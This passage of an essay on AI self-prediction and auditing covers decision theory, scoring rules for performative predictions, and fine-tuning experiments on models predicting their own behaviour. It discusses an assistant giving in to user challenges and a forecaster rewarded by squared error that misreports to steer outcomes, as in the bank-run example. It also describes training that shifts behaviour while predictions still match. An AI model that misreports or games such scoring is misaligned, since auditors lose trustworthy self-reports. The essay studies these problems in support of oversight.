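In his main reply, Rabinowicz agrees that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for its current options, because the offer of a bet changes how likely it is to act. He concludes that the agent may still have probabilities for those options, but that bets measure them poorly. He designs an arrangement to avoid the problem. The agent agrees to a price before learning whether it will have to buy the bet or sell it, so the agreement gives it no motive for or against acting. This works only if the agent cannot assign any probabilities to buying and selling,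 even equal ones, and judges each choice by its worst possible outcome. Rabinowicz admits that such conditions are rare.

Spohn also argues that probabilities for one's own options have no use, since an agent picks the option it likes best however probable that option is. Rabinowicz replies that they can save effort, because an agent may spend less time on an option it is unlikely to choose. These probabilities can also explain why some decisions are unstable. In Death in Damascus, a standard example, a traveller believes that Death is probably waiting in whichever city the traveller will choose. As the traveller leans towards Damascus, Damascus looks more dangerous and the other city looks better.

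James Joyce, whose theorem about accuracy supports the case for coherence, also rejects the strong thesis. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) quotes him as saying that being unable to elicit these probabilities with wagers shows "only that they are difficult to measure". In Joyce's account, deciding involves a belief about what one will decide. The belief that one will choose an option strengthens as that option looks better, and it is self-fulfilling, so it is evidence for its own truth. It does not justify the act, but Joyce thinks it is needed to explain how deliberation causes action.

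Alan Hájek objects that the strong thesis would leave gaps in an agent's beliefs. The agent would lose its probability for an act when it started to deliberate and regain it when it finished. While deliberating, it would also lack probabilities for events that depend on the act. If Hájek is choosing between Italy and Iraq for a holiday, and his wife will worry only if he picks Iraq, he could not assign a probability to her worrying. An onlooker could, even though Hájek knows more about his own leanings.

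### How much of the dispute is about words

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are common. In their example, a detective was 75% confident that the butler did it, then found new evidence and is now thinking it over. It would be misleading to say that she is still 75% confident, but she has not yet settled on another figure. They regard deliberation as a similar period of updating.

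Liu and Price also argue that much of the disagreement depends on what people mean by "credence" and "belief". In Ramsey's theory, an agent's choices among bets define its credences. The agent's current choice is part of the evidence for its credences, so the theory cannot assign a credence about that choice. But the theory is easy to extend. Liu and Price imagine someone who carries a digital assistant that predicts what they will do. If the person and the device count as one agent, that agent has probabilities for its current acts. Joyce's theory differs from Ramsey's mainly in counting an intention that is still forming as a kind of belief.

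Despite the different terms, Liu and Price find agreement on what Joyce calls *evidential autonomy*, the idea that an agent may, while deciding, ignore evidence about what it is likely to do. They connect this idea with what philosophers call *transparency*. Someone who asks themselves whether they believe it is raining normally answers by looking at the weather rather than examining their own mind. Similarly, an agent that asks itself mid-decision what it will do normally answers by considering what to do.

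This diagnosis is persuasive, and transparency may help explain why a model asked how often it would do something tends to answer "I would not". An auditor can check any forecast against the observed rate of the behaviour without deciding whether the model's state is a "credence".

### Why most audit questions escape the argument

The betting argument applies to an act the agent is now choosing. An assistant answering a question about a physician when none is present has no such choice to make. Levi allows an agent to predict its choices at other times as it would predict someone else's. Joyce and Ramsey make similar exceptions. Rabinowicz points out that the strong thesis covers only unconditional probabilities, so it does not exclude P(a|c), the form of a conditional self-belief.

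The exemption has limits, because the argument extends to any event that depends on the current choice. An agent that bets it will perform an act gains a reason to perform it later. Rabinowicz considers an agent that forgets each bet immediately after making it, and worries that this makes the bets pure fiction. Such forgetting is easy to arrange for a language model with no memory across conversations, because an auditor can have the model bet in one conversation and observe its behaviour in another.

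How an agent should answer a question about its future act can also depend on whether the act is up to the agent. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova describes someone who has kept 30% of their past exercise resolutions and is thinking of running a marathon. Another runner is sure to train but has a 30% chance of winning a place by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but the first runner would be wrong to treat their training as a matter of luck, since they decide whether to give up. Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but does not rule it out. Past failures are still useful, for example as a reason to arrange support.

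### Predictions that feed back

Suppose that an assistant states the probability p that it will give in to the next challenge, and that the statement stays in the conversation. If a higher figure makes it more careful, the actual probability might be

f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p

If the assistant predicts that it will give in 0% of the time, it gives in 60% of the time, and if it predicts 60%, it gives in 30% of the time. Both predictions are wrong, although each would have been right if stating it had not affected the behaviour. If f(p) is the rate at which the assistant gives in after predicting p, an accurate prediction has to be a *fixed point*, where f(p) = p. Here f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p, so the only accurate prediction is 40%.

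An auditor might hope to get this answer by rewarding accuracy. A *proper scoring rule* gives a forecaster its best expected score when it reports its true belief, provided that the report does not affect the outcome. Squared error is a standard example. Score the outcome as 1 if the assistant gives in and 0 if it holds. The expected squared error is then

[p − f(p)]² + f(p) × [1 − f(p)] = 0.6 − 1.7p + 2p²

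which is lowest at p = 1.7/4 = 0.425, not at the fixed point.

| Report | Actual rate | Error from misreporting | Error from chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.425 | 0.3875 | 0.00141 | 0.23734 | 0.23875 |

Even a forecast that gives the correct probability of a single outcome has some error from chance, which is largest when the probability is 50%. When the assistant overstates its rate, it pushes the actual rate further from 50% and makes the outcome easier to predict. This reduces the error from chance by more than the error the false report adds.

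The distortion here is under four percentage points. An auditor can nearly remove it by scoring the report against a rate instead of a single outcome. If the assistant makes the same statement in 100 separate conversations and the auditor compares that statement with the share of conversations in which the assistant gives in, the error from chance is 100 times smaller. The best report is then about 0.4002.

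Sometimes no accurate report exists. Suppose an operator adds a warning to the system prompt whenever the assistant predicts a rate of 10% or more, and that the warning lowers the actual rate from 21% to 5%. Then

f(p) = 21% if p is below 10%, and f(p) = 5% if p is 10% or more.

If the assistant predicts 21%, the operator adds the warning and the rate is 5%. If it predicts 5%, the operator does nothing and the rate is 21%. Every other prediction is also wrong. This happens because f jumps at 10%; a continuous f always has a fixed point. The operator could remove the jump by adding the warning at random, with a probability that rises steadily from zero at a prediction of 5% to one at a prediction of 15%. The fixed point would then be about 11.2%. It is simpler to ask the assistant for two predictions, one with the warning and one without, because the operator's response does not change either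 of them.

### What scoring rules can and cannot do

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the example is typical. They call a prediction *performative* if it can influence the outcome. They prove that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, some cases have exactly one fixed point but another report earns a better expected score. If f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best report is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of exactly zero or one.

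They also limit how large the error can be. For squared error and a yes-or-no outcome, the limit simplifies to

|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |p − 0.5|

where L is the largest amount by which the actual probability can move per unit of change in the report. In the example L is 0.5 and the report is 0.075 from one half, so the error is at most 0.0375, which is exactly what it is. A prediction with little influence is therefore nearly accurate, and so is one close to 50%.

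For yes-or-no outcomes, other scoring rules can make the error as small as an auditor likes, if L has a known limit. However, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule this accurate penalises the same small mistake much more heavily at some probabilities than at others. With L at 0.5 and a permitted error of about 0.7 percentage points, the rule in their proof makes a small mistake near two-thirds count about 360 times as much as the same mistake near one half. A model trained on such a rule might therefore learn to predict well only in part of the range.

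With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. This would apply to an assistant that can hold its position, give in or ask for a source. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the best report under squared error was an average straight-line distance of 0.100 from the actual distribution and 0.152 from the fixed point. These results concern scores based on a single outcome, so they do not rule out averaging over repeated conversations. The simulations use simple linear influences, and nobody knows how closely real assistants resemble them.

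A self-prediction can also be accurate when the behaviour is bad, as when an assistant says it will usually give in and then does. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a similar problem with an AI system that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and whose predictions depositors read. In their example, if the system published a probability of 10%, 60% or 90%, the actual probability of a run would match it. A system rewarded for low squared error would have an incentive to publish 10% or 90% rather than 60%, because both make the outcome easier to predict, but no incentive to choose whichever of the two is better for the bank.

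One alternative is to choose each prediction as though the outcome were already settled, then observe the new outcome and repeat. If the assistant in the first example starts by predicting 0%, the auditor measures 60%. Using each measured rate as the next prediction gives 60%, 30%, 45%, 37.5% and 41.25%, approaching 40%. The assistant does not gain at any step by steering the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several learning methods of this kind lead to fixed points under suitable conditions. The prediction must not influence the outcome too strongly, or each correction will overshoot by more than the last. If there are several fixed points, the one the process reaches depends on the first prediction.

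### Training a model on its own record

When developers measure a model's behaviour and then fine-tune the model to state the result, the behaviour may change. Blandfort and Pawar followed this procedure with four models, using yes-or-no questions that Anthropic had generated with a language model. They measured each model's *acquiescence gap*, which is how much more often the model affirms a behaviour when the affirming answer is "yes" than when it is "no". They chose this measure because it varies a lot between models, so general knowledge about AI assistants is little help in predicting it.

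In each training example, the model saw a few related questions and had to predict how many times out of 100 it would answer yes to questions like these. The correct answer was its own measured rate. Blandfort and Pawar then tested the models on 40 categories held out of training and measured their behaviour again. The table shows how well the predictions correlated with behaviour and how many percentage points the gap moved.

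| Model | Before training | After training, with new behaviour | After training, with old behaviour | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 4 |

Training taught all four models to predict their own behaviour better, but it also changed that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem and conclude that after one round of training, a model may still partly describe its earlier behaviour. Their figures clearly support this conclusion only for Qwen. They use Llama as the main example because its behaviour changed most, but its predictions fitted its new behaviour much better than its old behaviour. The predictions may have followed the change in behaviour, or the behaviour may have moved towards the predictions.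 Correlations cannot distinguish between these explanations, and they would also miss a shift that raised every rate equally.

Part of the improvement on other tests did not reflect better self-knowledge. On the test of demographic bias, the correlation between Gemma's self-predictions and its behaviour rose by 0.41. But training also made Gemma more typical, so the correlation between its behaviour and the average behaviour of other models rose by 0.12. Blandfort and Pawar subtract the second increase from the first, which leaves 0.29. For Llama, the same calculation leaves only 0.09.

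The models also learned only the kind of prediction they had practised. In a separate experiment, Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama on 30,000 examples to predict properties of its responses to individual prompts. Its accuracy on new examples rose from 46% to 74%, but the average correlation between its self-described rates and its behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. A developer who saw only the gain in accuracy would overestimate what the model had learned about itself.

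### Explanations that follow later changes

*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Like the CHIVE training of Karvonen and colleagues, its method trains a model to predict how editing a prompt would change its behaviour. The edit removes a cue, such as a hint in an exam question, and the model predicts whether its answer would change, and to what. Guo and colleagues took the correct predictions from the model's behaviour before training and never updated them.

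They also penalized changes in behaviour. Training minimized

error on the explanations + λ × KL(original answers ‖ current answers)

where the second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's answers and the current model's. The number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

The penalty reduced the drift but did not stop it, so some of the training answers became out of date. Qwen3-8B, the main model, still gave explanations that fitted its current behaviour better than the original behaviour it had learned from. On exam questions with hints, 88% of its explanations matched its current behaviour and 78.5% matched the original model's. Where the two behaviours called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its current behaviour 79% of the time on these questions, 82% for moral judgements of Reddit stories, and 63% for whether a user's stated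 role affected a refusal.

This could have happened just because the new behaviour was easier to explain. To check, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original model on the changed model's explanations. The copy explained the changed model correctly 78.5% of the time, well below the 88% that the changed model achieved when explaining itself.

The explanations also changed when other training changed the model's behaviour. Guo and colleagues trained the model to explain its answers to ordinary exam questions and, at the same time, to give particular answers to nonsense questions in the same format. It then correctly explained 90.5% of its answers to the nonsense questions, though its training included no examples of how to explain them. A model that had not seen the nonsense questions could explain those answers only at chance level. Training on ordinary chat data and on text that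 encouraged warmer replies also changed how the model responded to hints, and its explanations changed too. This extends Binder and colleagues' finding that a model's self-predictions changed when later training changed its behaviour.

Guo and colleagues suggest that the model learns to reuse the computation that produces its answer when it explains that answer. They copied activations from one prompt into another and measured the effect on the answer and on the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 across positions in the network, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty. The weaker correlation is consistent with that model's explanations, which matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour.

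### Why the two experiments differ

| | Blandfort and Pawar | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the model states | A rate across a family of questions | The effect of one cue in one prompt |
| What it can see | A few example questions | The exact prompt |
| How training treats drift | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with a penalty on drift |

Seeing the exact prompt probably matters a great deal, because the model can then simulate its answer, and its explanation can change whenever the answer does. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can't use simulation in this way to find the rate of a behaviour over many prompts. If so, training can only teach it to remember a figure, which nothing would update when the behaviour changed.

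The penalty also matters, at least for the explanations, which favoured current behaviour when λ was about 0.005. Guo and colleagues think this effect requires training answers that mostly agree with what the model does at that moment. When they controlled the agreement directly, the effect appeared at 70% but not at 60%. However, it also appeared when they used answers from a Llama model that agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples, though accuracy on current behaviour fell to 69%. The 70% threshold therefore cannot be general, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge other evidence against their account.

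Neither group trained a model to state rates while penalizing drift. That experiment would show how much of the difference comes from the penalty. The Llama result suggests that a large drift does not always make predictions out of date.

### What an auditor should do

The most important precaution is to measure behaviour again after any training that involves self-prediction, and to score the new predictions against the new rates. If a model gave in to 21% of physicians before training and gives in to 12% afterwards, a trained answer of 21% is wrong, even though it matches the training data. The auditor should also subtract any improvement in accuracy that comes from the model's behaviour becoming more typical, as Blandfort and Pawar did.

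Developers can penalize drift during training, but they still need the second measurement. Even with the penalty, Guo and colleagues' model changed its answer with the hint, without it, or both on about 20% of the exam questions. The penalty also applies only to the prompts that developers include, so behaviour on other prompts may change more.

If the second measurement shows a large shift, developers can train the model again on the new rates and repeat until its predictions match its behaviour. Gemma's predictions nearly matched its behaviour after one round. Developers should also compare the final rates with the original ones, because the two can match even though the model now behaves worse.
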